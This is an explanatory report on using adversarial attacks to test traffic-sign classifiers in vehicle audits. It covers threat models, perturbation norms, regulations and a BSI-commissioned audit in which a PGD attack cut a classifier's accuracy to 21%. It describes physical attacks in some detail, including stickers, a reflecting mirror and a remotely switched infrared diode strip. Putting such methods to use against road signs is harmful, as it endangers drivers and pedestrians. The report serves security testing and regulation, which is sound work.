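# Adversarial attacks on traffic-sign classifiers as a security test in automotive audits: attack types, parameter settings and reproducibility

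## Traffic-sign classifiers, adversarial attacks and vehicle audits

A traffic-sign classifier is a neural network that takes an image cropped around one road sign and outputs the sign's type, such as stop, give way or speed limit 30. It is part of traffic-sign recognition, a camera-based function now common in ordinary cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least thirteen offer the function.

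An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. The change can be a few stickers on the sign or an alteration to the pixel values that a person would hardly notice. Auditors have begun to use such attacks as pass-or-fail tests for classifiers, much as a laboratory tests a brake or a seat belt, but the result depends heavily on which attack the auditor runs and with which settings. In one published German audit, a classifier's accuracy fell to about 21% under an attack described only as "PGD" (an attack that takes repeated small steps) with a budget of 0.3.

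### From the camera to the dashboard

When a car approaches a 30 km/h sign, its front camera records the whole scene many times a second. A detector searches each full image for signs and marks a box around every one it finds. Software then cuts out the marked box and passes only that crop to the classifier. Researchers can test the detector separately with *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, which consists of 900 full camera images with zero to six signs each.

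Crops vary in size because distant signs fill fewer pixels than near ones. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, in *Man vs. Computer*, describe signs from German roads ranging from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels. None of the programs they compared could handle varying sizes, so software had to rescale every crop first, to 32 by 32 pixels for one neural network and 48 by 48 for another. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, used 299 by 299 for the larger of their two networks. Rescaling discards detail from large crops and adds artefacts to very small ones.

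The pixel values change too. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software commonly divides these values by 255 to put them between 0 and 1, and often then subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation. This matters for an attack test because the size of an attack is a number on one of these scales. A change of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps on the scale from 0 to 1, but less than one step on the original scale.

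The classifier then computes one score for each sign type it can recognise and outputs the type with the highest score. Cars differ in how they use this output. According to *Automated driving as an AI application area*, published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), an AI system's output can control the steering, brakes and accelerator directly, or conventional software can process it first.

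European law is more specific about speed limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires an intelligent speed assistance system to show the driver the limit it has determined. The system must also have a function that either warns a speeding driver or tries to hold the speed down. At normal driving speeds, it must determine the limit within two seconds after the car passes a numerical sign. The preamble allows such systems to use cameras, map data and machine learning, but gives a numerical sign that is actually present precedence over any other information in the vehicle (European Union, 2021). In a system built on that principle, a misread sign may override a correct map.

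Not every product has a separate detector and classifier. Wang and colleagues describe sign recognition systems as increasingly relying on object-detection networks, which locate a sign and identify its type together. A classifier that works on ready-made crops is convenient to test, but it is only one part of a car's sign recognition system, and in some cars only an approximation of it.

### The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark

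Most published tests need a common set of images, usually the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues built it because earlier results were not comparable. Research groups had reported recognition rates on their own, mostly unpublished images, which covered anywhere from 6 to 193 sign types. Stallkamp's team started with about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. After they dropped rare signs and short sequences, 43 sign types remained, with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images.

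Each physical sign contributes thirty images, taken as the car drove past it. All thirty go into the same part of the split, so no physical sign appears in both the training and test sets. At thirty images per sign, the 12,630 test images show only about 421 physical signs, so errors come in clusters. In the 2011 competition, a single overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of all errors made by the best entry, a committee of neural networks.

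That committee classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. The human test subjects averaged 98.84%, and the best of them reached 99.22%. GTSRB therefore left little room for improvement in ordinary recognition from the start. Researchers still use it to study attacks because it is public, is small enough for quick experiments, and has a fixed split between training and test images. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) names GTSRB and LISA, an American dataset, as the traffic-sign datasets to which researchers often apply attacks first developed on general images.

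GTSRB's range is narrow by current standards. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) list 22 sign datasets and add their own, which has over a million images in 454 categories from around the world. A classifier sold across Europe has to recognise many signs that GTSRB does not contain, including at night.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f be the classifier, x a crop that it classifies correctly, y the true label, and d a change to the pixel values. The altered image x + d is an adversarial example if

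f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, measured by a chosen norm, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Every value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1 for the image to remain valid. Without a budget, replacing the picture of a stop sign with a picture of another sign would count as an attack. The budget stands in for the requirement that people still recognise the sign correctly, which is hard to write as a formula.

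A three-pixel grey image with the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and three possible changes to it illustrate how the common norms differ. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L-infinity is the largest single change.

| Change d | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, −0.20, 0) | 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0, −0.60) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (0.30, 0.30, −0.30) | 3 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

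An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows the first and third changes but not the second, while an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the second, so a budget is incomplete without its norm. The gap between the norms also grows with image size. A colour crop of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.3 gives an L2 length of about 16.6 but an L-infinity size of still only 0.3.

### Threat models

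A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Each of these affects how hard the test is.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) counted every answer other than "street sign" as a success when searching for the best place to put a light source in front of a sign. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, so the condition becomes f(x + d) = t for a chosen label t. BSI gives the example of a stop sign that an AI system recognises as a 100 km/h speed limit. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve, but they let the attacker choose a more dangerous error, since misreading a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit is worse than misreading it as "give way".

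A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and its gradients, which show how the error responds to each pixel. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) classes RP2, a method for designing stickers and printed patterns that fool sign classifiers, as a white-box attack. A black-box attacker has access only to the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues worked under this restriction when they tested commercial cars with closed software, so they used attack patterns computed on publicly available models and checked whether these also worked on the cars. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical ones and says white-box attacks are studied to test a system against the worst case. An auditor can defend either choice, but the two tests measure different things.

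Finally, attacks differ in where the change is made. A digital attack alters pixel values after the camera has taken the image, as Berghoff and colleagues did with stored GTSRB pictures. A physical attack alters the sign or the light on it beforehand. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier classified it as 80 km/h. *The Outline of Deception* notes that physical changes usually have to be much larger than digital ones because they must work at different distances and angles and in changing light. Pixel norms describe physical changes poorly, so researchers often report the share of the sign's surface that is covered instead.

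The infrared attack by Kühr and colleagues is an example of a fully specified threat model. The attacker wants to cause a misclassification by means that passers-by cannot see. The attacker does not know the model's weights, but does know whether the car's camera lacks a filter against infrared light. The equipment is a cheap rotating strip of infrared diodes, which the attacker mounts at the sign once and then switches on remotely for selected vehicles. The attack also needs a camera exposure long enough to capture a full rotation, which in practice limits it to dawn or night. These details let readers judge whether a given car is exposed, which they could not do from the label "black-box" alone.

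### Accuracy and attack success

Accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and it means little without a definition of an attempt.

Suppose a classifier gets 96 of 100 images right, and 24 of those 96 are still right after an untargeted attack. Accuracy is 96% and accuracy under attack is 24%. The attack has turned 72 correct answers into wrong ones, so its success rate is 72 out of 96, or 75%. An auditor who also counts the four images that were already wrong gets 76 out of 100, or 76%. Berghoff and colleagues use a robustness score calculated only on images the model classified correctly before the attack, which here is 24 out of 96, or 25%. If the attack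 is instead targeted and 30 of the 72 wrong answers carry the chosen label, its success rate is 30 out of 96, or 31%, although the classifier is wrong just as often.

How results are counted matters even more in small physical experiments. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign, which was photographed from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres. Four standard networks classified the photographs and were right in 6 of 16 cases, an accuracy under attack of 37.5%. Whether the other ten cases count as successful attacks depends on how the same networks read the clean sign from the same distances. The 16 results are also not independent trials, because they all come from one sign. Wang and colleagues instead counted combinations of sign type, attack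 method, surrogate model and vehicle, and 28 of 30 combinations showed no effect, which gives a success rate of 6.67%.

### Audits and the parties to them

In an audit, the auditor gathers evidence and records whether a product meets each written requirement. A requirement about attacks needs a pass threshold, which is the score a system must reach.

The central procedure for cars in Europe is type approval, the official decision that a vehicle type meets the rules and may be sold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines the main roles. A member state's approval authority can issue, refuse or withdraw certificates, and it designates the technical services that carry out tests and inspections. The manufacturer is responsible for all aspects of the approval, even if it was not directly involved in every stage of design and construction.

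That last provision matters because carmakers often buy the camera and its software from a supplier, which may then be the only party that holds the classifier's weights. A technical service that wants to run a white-box attack needs those weights. Otherwise, it has to let the supplier run the attack and rely on the supplier's account of what was done. Other bodies can work on audits without granting approvals. BSI, for example, began in 2022 to develop requirements, test methods and tools for auditing AI systems in vehicles, as a first step towards a technical guideline.

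### Security tests and safety tests

A safety test checks how a system copes with unintended problems, such as fog, a faded sign or a dirty lens. In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) ran such a test by injecting camera failures into sign images and checking which countermeasures caught the resulting errors. A security test assumes an adversary who looks for the system's weak points and chooses inputs that exploit them. A fault that random conditions would trigger once in ten thousand signs may be tolerable for safety, but an attacker who knows how to trigger it can do so every time.

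Robustness to natural disturbances does not carry over to small, independent pixel changes. Berghoff and colleagues trained two classifiers on GTSRB, with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%. Both scored at least 93.9% for robustness to random noise, rotation and changes of brightness or hue. When the test allowed small independent changes to all pixels, within an L-infinity budget, about half the images remained robust for the less accurate network and virtually none for the more accurate one. The researchers expected specialised attacks to lower the scores further, since their study dealt mainly with natural disturbances.

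The boundary is not always sharp. People put stickers on city signs without meaning to fool a car, and the same study found very low robustness to a single generic sticker of varying size and position. It counted an image as robust only if the network labelled it correctly under every variation tested, which is stricter than averaging over random conditions. A security test differs in that the tester designs the sticker, or the pixel change, against the classifier.

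European approval tests for speed assistance address safety rather than security. The European Commission requires that the signs used in the assessment show no significant damage, such as fading, bending or vandalism. A sign visibly altered by a sticker does not meet this condition, so a car can meet the two-second requirement without ever having been tested on such a sign.

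## What vehicle rules and standards say about adversarial attacks

The speed-assistance tests leave out altered signs because they are safety tests, so attacks on sign reading fit better under the security rules. Those rules require carmakers to consider manipulated sensor data, but none of the main UN and EU vehicle rules specifies an adversarial attack on a classifier, a perturbation budget or a pass threshold. Auditors therefore have to derive the test from general duties, and the standards that could help them are voluntary.

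### UN Regulation 155 and its list of threats

The main security rule for cars is UN Regulation 155. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers it under a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (2023), 58 parties were applying it at the time of a vote in June 2023. In the EU, it has covered all new cars since July 2024. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), binds the manufacturer of any car, lorry, bus or trailer with at least one electronic control unit.

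The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how its organisation manages cyber security. For each vehicle type, it must then carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, take proportionate countermeasures and test them sufficiently before approval. The approval authority or its technical service checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high in the assessment. If the manufacturer has rated sticker attacks as a low risk, the authority may well not test them.

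Annex 5 lists the threats that every risk assessment must consider. These include spoofed messages, such as false vehicle-to-vehicle radio or satellite positioning messages, and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The entry closest to an attack on a sign is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. However, this entry is listed under physical manipulation of systems, and a sticker on a sign leaves the vehicle untouched. The manufacturer must also assess "any other relevant risk", and an auditor can argue that this covers sticker attacks because researchers have published enough of them.

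The countermeasures in the annex are poorly suited to road signs. To counter spoofing, the vehicle must verify that a message is authentic, but a road sign has no digital signature. UNECE's suggestion to correlate data from different sources is more useful. For a speed limit, this could mean comparing the camera's reading with the map. However, that advice is in tension with the EU's speed-assistance rule, whose preamble gives the sign priority over the map.

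The regulation also sets no numbers for such a test. Each approval authority adopts its own minimum performance levels and uploads them to a shared database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. Other authorities can comment, and if a disagreement persists, a UNECE working party agrees on a common interpretation. An authority could therefore enter an attack and a budget in the database without a change to the regulation.

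A supplement in force since January 2024 reworked the spoofing examples but did not add road signs. The proposals that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for spring 2026 mostly concern vehicles built in several stages, separate approval of components, and risks from companies that operate automated vehicles.

Manufacturers have some grounds for ranking sign attacks low. BSI evaluated 107 reports of automotive vulnerabilities and incidents from February 2024 to March 2025. Of the 59 it classified by origin, 46 came from security analyses or research, and criminal exploitation was rare, according to heise online's *BSI* (2025). BSI still counts manipulative inputs to AI components and vehicle sensors among the risks.

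### Rating a sticker under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to carry out the kind of risk assessment that Regulation 155 requires. The standard is voluntary, but the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the two are closely matched. Regulation 155 cites the standard in a footnote as an example of what an authority's assessors should know.

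The analyst starts from a damage scenario, such as a car driving at 80 km/h through a 30 km/h zone, then describes a possible cause in a threat scenario (the car misreads the sign) and the attacker's steps in an attack path. The analyst then gives each path an attack-feasibility rating based on how easily someone could carry it out successfully. One method, from a non-binding annex, assigns points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attack needs. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

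The example scores for four sticker attacks use the standard's point scales, but the values chosen are illustrative, and another analyst could defend different ones.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a published sticker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Design one on a public model | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High |
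| Design one on the supplier's secret weights | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 22 | Low |
| Buy the car and experiment for months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 28 | Very low |

The attacker has easy access in every row because the sign stands on a public road. The third row corresponds to a white-box attack, and half of its points come from the weights being secret. A manufacturer that follows the method can therefore rate the white-box attack as hardly feasible and leave this worst case out of its tests.

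The ratings in the first two rows have a different weakness. Both attacks are easy to attempt but may not work on the car in question, because most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial vehicles had no effect. The rating is meant to cover success, yet none of the five factors measures how likely the sticker is to fool the camera. An analyst has to account for this indirectly, for example by adding the months needed to find a sticker that works, which would raise the second row from 8 points to 21 and lower its feasibility from high to low. Feasibility can rise again just as fast. Once somebody publishes a sticker that works on a particular car, the next attacker only has to print it, and even the path in the fourth row drops from 28 points to 1. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, which matters more here than the first score.

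Finally, the analyst combines feasibility with the severity of the damage into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decides whether to reduce or accept the risk. The standard leaves the choice of test to the company. It does not specify any attack on a neural network, a perturbation budget or the accuracy that a classifier must keep.

### The safety standards

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It is voluntary, although suppliers' contracts commonly require it. Its risk levels, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), run from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level depends on how severe the harm would be (S1 to S3), how often the car is in the relevant driving situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (C1 to C3). The standard sets the level in a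 table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while hazards with lower sums need only ordinary quality management.

The safety requirements for the same classifier can differ greatly depending on what the car does with its output. If a car misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h and accelerates by itself in a residential street, deaths are possible (S3), the situation is common (E4) and the driver can usually brake in time (C2). These ratings add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C. If the car only displays the wrong limit, almost any driver can cope, and no ASIL may be needed.

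An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a system. It is a poor measure of the risk from an attack, because its exposure rating reflects how often a driving situation occurs naturally, and an attacker can choose the location. A severe and uncontrollable hazard in a very rare situation (S3, E1, C3) gets only ASIL A, even if someone could put a sticker on the sign where that situation arises. A classifier that misreads an altered sign has also not malfunctioned in the usual sense, because its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers such insufficient performance but excludes cyber security threats. ISO 26262 requires only that safety and security teams exchange information.

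ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends vehicle safety work to AI. It guides developers in deriving safety requirements for an AI component, managing its data, arguing that it is safe enough and monitoring it in use. *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, Wallace Ruiz's presentation for the testing company DEKRA, lists the specification among the references for AI security, although it covers safety. The specification is voluntary and prescribes no attack, attack budget or pass threshold for sign recognition.

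### Robustness as something to prove: ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods. The second, from 2023, deals with formal methods, which try to prove a property mathematically instead of checking examples. One such property is stability. For a sign image x and a set D of altered versions of it, the classifier f is stable if

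f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in D.

With an L-infinity budget, D contains every valid image that differs from x by at most ε in each value. A successful attack disproves stability by producing one x′ in D with a different answer, but a failed attack doesn't prove stability, because another attack might succeed. A formal proof rules out every such x′, though only for that x and that D. For large networks, the calculation often takes too long or is inconclusive.

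The series is voluntary. It gives an auditor a precise way to write a requirement, but the auditor must choose the set D. It specifies no ε for traffic signs and no share of test images on which the classifier must be stable. Stickers are harder to express as D than small pixel changes because their position, angle and lighting all vary.

### Speed assistance and automated driving

The EU's speed-assistance regulation binds manufacturers and requires direct tests of sign reading. Its two-second requirement shows that European law can set numerical criteria for this function, but none of the regulation's tests use manipulated signs or altered images.

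The EU has a specific regulation for automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. In its preamble, the European Commission explains that the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios. Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues list the regulation's twelve groups of performance requirements in *Tests and Audit Requirements*, a report from a French research project. One group covers cyber security and software updates, but none refers to an AI component, so the regulation applies to a traffic-sign classifier only as an unnamed part of the driving system.

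UNECE's vehicle forum approved a broader UN regulation on 24 June 2026 (ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth do so, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. Enough objections to block it look unlikely, because the countries that took part in the June vote under this agreement were unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

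An attack test with a fixed score would fit awkwardly into the draft rules on automated driving systems. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could include attack test results in its safety case, and an auditor could then question the choice of attack. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* aligns the reporting of cyber security incidents with Regulation 155 where that regulation applies.

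### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law considered here that mentions adversarial examples by name. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", poisoned training data and other attacks. Providers must also declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, according to a summary of the article by the company BAUER GROUP. Article 15 does not specify the norm or size of an attack, or a score that systems must reach. The European standards bodies are still working on the technical detail.

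However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because the Act puts vehicles covered by the type-approval regulation in a separate list of products to which only a few of its articles apply. The Act instead amends the vehicle laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes future technical rules on AI safety components. Manufacturers will face a binding requirement on adversarial examples only if the Commission includes one in those rules.

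The Act's definition of a safety component covers any component whose failure endangers health or safety. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, argue that practically all AI involved in operating an automated vehicle meets this definition, but they regard vehicle warnings as not safety-relevant. On that reading, a sign classifier that controls the car's speed would be covered, but the same classifier might not be if it only warns the driver. They call for a clear definition of which AI systems count as safety components, and in which context.

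The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in summer 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 15 will not become binding on carmakers on either date, because type-approved vehicles still depend on the sector rules.

### BSI's A5 draft

In July 2026, BSI published a draft audit framework for AI called A5, short for AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture, which was open for comment until 31 August. According to usd's *A5* (2026), the framework is for providers and operators of all kinds of AI systems, and its first criteria form a baseline module that is independent of technology and application. Auditors can use such a module to check whether a provider has tested for manipulated inputs, but it is too general to specify a maximum change in pixel values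 or a list of road signs. BSI has worked on vehicle-specific tests separately, in a requirement catalogue with the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT.

A5's audit method comes from C5, BSI's catalogue for cloud security, and from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance reports. Auditors judge evidence against stated criteria and issue a report. BSI's earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* states that an audit report does not necessarily mean that robustness is appropriate for the application, and that users have to judge this themselves. The same caution seems right for a car classifier with a clean A5 report.

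### Should a rule fix the attack?

One argument for fixed parameters is that they would stop manufacturers from seeking approval wherever the test is easiest. Suppose one approval authority attacks classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another uses 0.3. A classifier could pass the first test and fail the second. Because countries under the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, the manufacturer could apply to the first authority and sell the car in both countries. Fixed values would also let buyers compare products and let engineers know the target before they start. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, the independent crash-test programme, announces its procedures in advance, so manufacturers can plan for them during development.

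That predictability is also the main objection to fixed attacks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that developers could tune a system to react to standardised test targets but not, for example, to pedestrians in different clothing. A supplier could likewise train its classifier against the one attack that a rule names, while an attacker could use a different one. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also contrast older regulations, which set a few test conditions and pass criteria only for those, with newer ones, which require good performance across a wide range of conditions and let regulators retest cars on the market. A rule with fixed attacks would be a step back towards the older type.

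They would also become outdated. The supplement that revised the spoofing examples in Regulation 155 took nine months from its proposal in April 2023 to enter into force, although it only improved explanations and nobody voted against it. Several new attack methods can appear in that time.

Wallace Ruiz proposes a requirement that a given adversarial pattern, within a given perturbation boundary, must not push the prediction error above a given limit. The wording stays the same, and the auditor sets the pattern, boundary and limit for each product. The proposal belongs to SESIP, a security certification scheme for connected devices, and the attack becomes harder as the assurance level rises. Level 2 uses random changes or publicly available tools, level 3 uses state-of-the-art attacks designed for the application, and levels 4 and 5 call for formal or semi-formal arguments. Ruiz identifies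 the lack of a catalogue of attack methods as a gap.

Level 2 is the weak point because a certificate based on random changes alone could go to a classifier that even a modest attack defeats. The classifiers that Berghoff and colleagues tested withstood random noise far better than small independent pixel changes.

It would probably be better to test each classifier with a fixed attack as a common minimum, plus a second attack that the auditor chooses after examining that classifier. The fixed attack would keep results comparable and could be revised on a schedule. The second would be less predictable for the manufacturer, and its results would be harder to compare between products, but these drawbacks come with testing against an opponent who adapts.

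| Instrument | Binding? | Manipulated sensor input | Attack, budget or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, manufacturers | Yes, in general terms | None for classifiers |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Through the risk assessment | None |
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | No, covers malfunctions | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Only as a safety matter | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary | As altered model inputs | Methods, no fixed values |
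| EU speed-assistance rule | Yes, manufacturers | No | Sign-reading criteria, no attack |
| EU 2022/1426 | Yes, manufacturers | Through general cyber security | None for classifiers |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, but not directly for type-approved cars | Yes | Names adversarial examples, no values |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Not before January 2027 | Through the safety case | Few strict pass/fail criteria |
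| BSI A5 | Voluntary, draft | General AI criteria | No sign-specific test in the baseline |

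## A published audit of a traffic-sign classifier, step by step

BSI's vehicle-specific work aimed to establish what an auditor should require of a neural network in a car and how to test it, which the rules leave open. In 2022 BSI commissioned ZF to prepare requirements and test methods, with TÜViT as a third partner. At the launch, Hammerschmidt reported in *R&D project develops security guidelines for AI applications in cars* that the partners would simulate several adversarial attacks on a sign recognition system, for example to make it read a 60 km/h sign as 120. In the medium term, they wanted a technical guideline that UNECE could use.

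The project, AIMobilityAuditPrep, produced a catalogue of 50 requirements in December 2022. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, published by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues in 2023, describes how they derived the catalogue and tried out three of the requirements on a traffic-sign classifier. The eight authors, who came from all three partners, trained the classifier themselves. They were testing the audit method and did not assess any carmaker's product. They had full access to the model, which a technical service testing a supplier's camera may not get.

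### The catalogue of 50 requirements

The team collected the requirements that apply to AI from existing safety and security standards and wrote its own where the standards had none. The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation over the whole life of a system, but not fairness or privacy. Some apply to the entire driving function and others only to its AI component.

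The catalogue gives a recommendation for each requirement at each ASIL, the risk level from ISO 26262, so an auditor who knows a function's level can look up which requirements apply. Alagarswamy and colleagues print three of the 50 requirements in full, and all three are "highly recommended" at every level from A to D. The risk level therefore doesn't affect whether the auditor tests these three, and their wording doesn't make the test stricter for a riskier function.

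Requirement 7 is the one that can turn an attack into an audit test: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." It is based on test methods that ISO 26262 already recommends for ordinary electronics. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a set of slides for a conference of the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists these methods, which include deliberately injecting faults, guessing likely errors, stress tests and tests of resistance to interference. The project team widened the worst case to include bad weather and light, adversarial attacks, and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as power consumption.

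The team also rated how much work each requirement takes to apply. Requirement 7 scored high for testability but needs "major" concretisation for each new use. It doesn't specify a performance measure, a worst case or a limit, so the outcome depends mostly on how those are defined.

### Why the team chose traffic signs

To test the requirements, the team compared ten uses of AI in driving and rated each on five points. The ratings are relative, so "low" means low compared with the other nine.

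| Use | Safety relevance | Complexity | Difficulty of attack | Resources needed | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | High | Complex | Medium | High | High |
| Lane keeping | High | Medium | Simple | Medium | Medium |
| Lane changing | High | Complex | Medium | High | High |
| Adaptive cruise control | High | Medium | Complex | High | Medium |
| Global path planning | None | Simple | Unrealistic | High | Low |
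| Traffic-sign assistant | Low | Simple | Simple | Low | Medium |
| Driver monitoring | Medium | Medium | Unrealistic | Medium | Low |
| Map-based localisation | High | Medium | Complex | High | Low |
| Road-user detection | High | Complex | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Behaviour prediction | High | Complex | Unrealistic | Medium | Low |

The team first dropped path planning, driver monitoring and behaviour prediction, because an attacker could hardly reach the AI component directly. It then dropped collision avoidance, lane changing, cruise control and localisation, which typically need larger models and have fewer suitable datasets. Of the three remaining functions, lane keeping and road-user detection matter more for safety than the traffic-sign assistant. The team chose the sign assistant because it was simpler and needed fewer resources, and the team wanted to test as many requirements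 as its resources allowed.

This is a sensible starting point, and the paper discloses it, but it limits where the numbers apply. The paper defines the assistant as a function that only shows signs to the driver and cannot change the car's speed. It then assumes that the assistant might be classed as ASIL A if an automated system used its output to regulate speed within a certain range. A pass threshold that is adequate for displaying signs may be far too low for a system that steers the car.

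### Requirement 7 in three steps

The team trained the classifier, a ResNet-18 (a widely used image network with 18 layers), on the standard GTSRB training images. They used no augmentation, meaning they added no copies of the images with altered brightness, angle or weather. They left out the detector, reasoning that cars typically have one detector for all kinds of road users and objects and pass its crops to specialised classifiers. According to von Twickel, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on ordinary images.

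Each requirement then went through the same three steps. First, the auditor chose the parameters and justified them, with help from domain experts if necessary. Second, the auditor described the procedure, which could be a measurement, an examination of evidence such as documents and code, or both. Third, the auditor gave a verdict of pass or fail.

For Requirement 7, the team chose accuracy as the performance measure, heavy rain as the worst case, and more than 90% as the target. The team's brief rationale was that the imagined car drives in Germany, where heavy rain is common, and that an accuracy of 90% would still make the assistant reliable enough.

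The procedure called for images that were not used to train the model and that covered every sign type in heavy rain. An auditor may photograph signs in real rain or use software to add rain to dry pictures. The team used software, applying a ready-made rain effect from the image library Albumentations.

It then repeated the procedure with a PGD attack in place of the rain. The perturbation budget was 0.3, but the published account does not give the norm or pixel scale for this number. The exact counts are in von Twickel's slides.

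| Worst case | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated heavy rain | 2,580 | 2,031 | 78.72% | Over 90% | Fail |
| PGD, budget 0.3 | 2,580 | 552 | 21.40% | Over 90% | Fail |

The classifier is right on almost all unaltered images, so the second row corresponds to an attack success rate of about 78% if any wrong answer counts as a success.

Alagarswamy and colleagues present the threshold and the worst case only as examples, and say that a real audit would need domain experts to justify these choices. Experts would also have to judge whether the strength and structure of the simulated raindrops are realistic. The researchers add that PGD works in the digital domain, and that physical attacks are a larger threat and more important to test against. Two of them, Woitschek and Schneider, used black-box methods in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep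 Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) to design physical changes that can fool sign recognition under different environmental conditions.

The missing augmentation deserves more weight than it gets in the audit. Berghoff and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later audit, had trained their own sign classifiers with random crops, rotations and colour changes. They found that a network's weaknesses depended at least partly on which disturbances were included in its training, and they expected carmakers' models to be more robust on average. A network trained without artificial rain will probably do badly in it. The 79% is therefore weak evidence about the cameras in cars on the road, but it does show how the requirement works.

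### The two requirements that the classifier passed

Under requirement 30, the training, test and evaluation data must be independent. The team examined the documentation and code, found that the code split the data into three sets with no shared images before training, and recorded a pass. But these sets can still share physical signs, because GTSRB contains thirty pictures of each one. The team warns that images from one recording should not end up in different sets, but reports no check for this. The problem would arise if the training images were split at random, but not if GTSRB's official test set were used.

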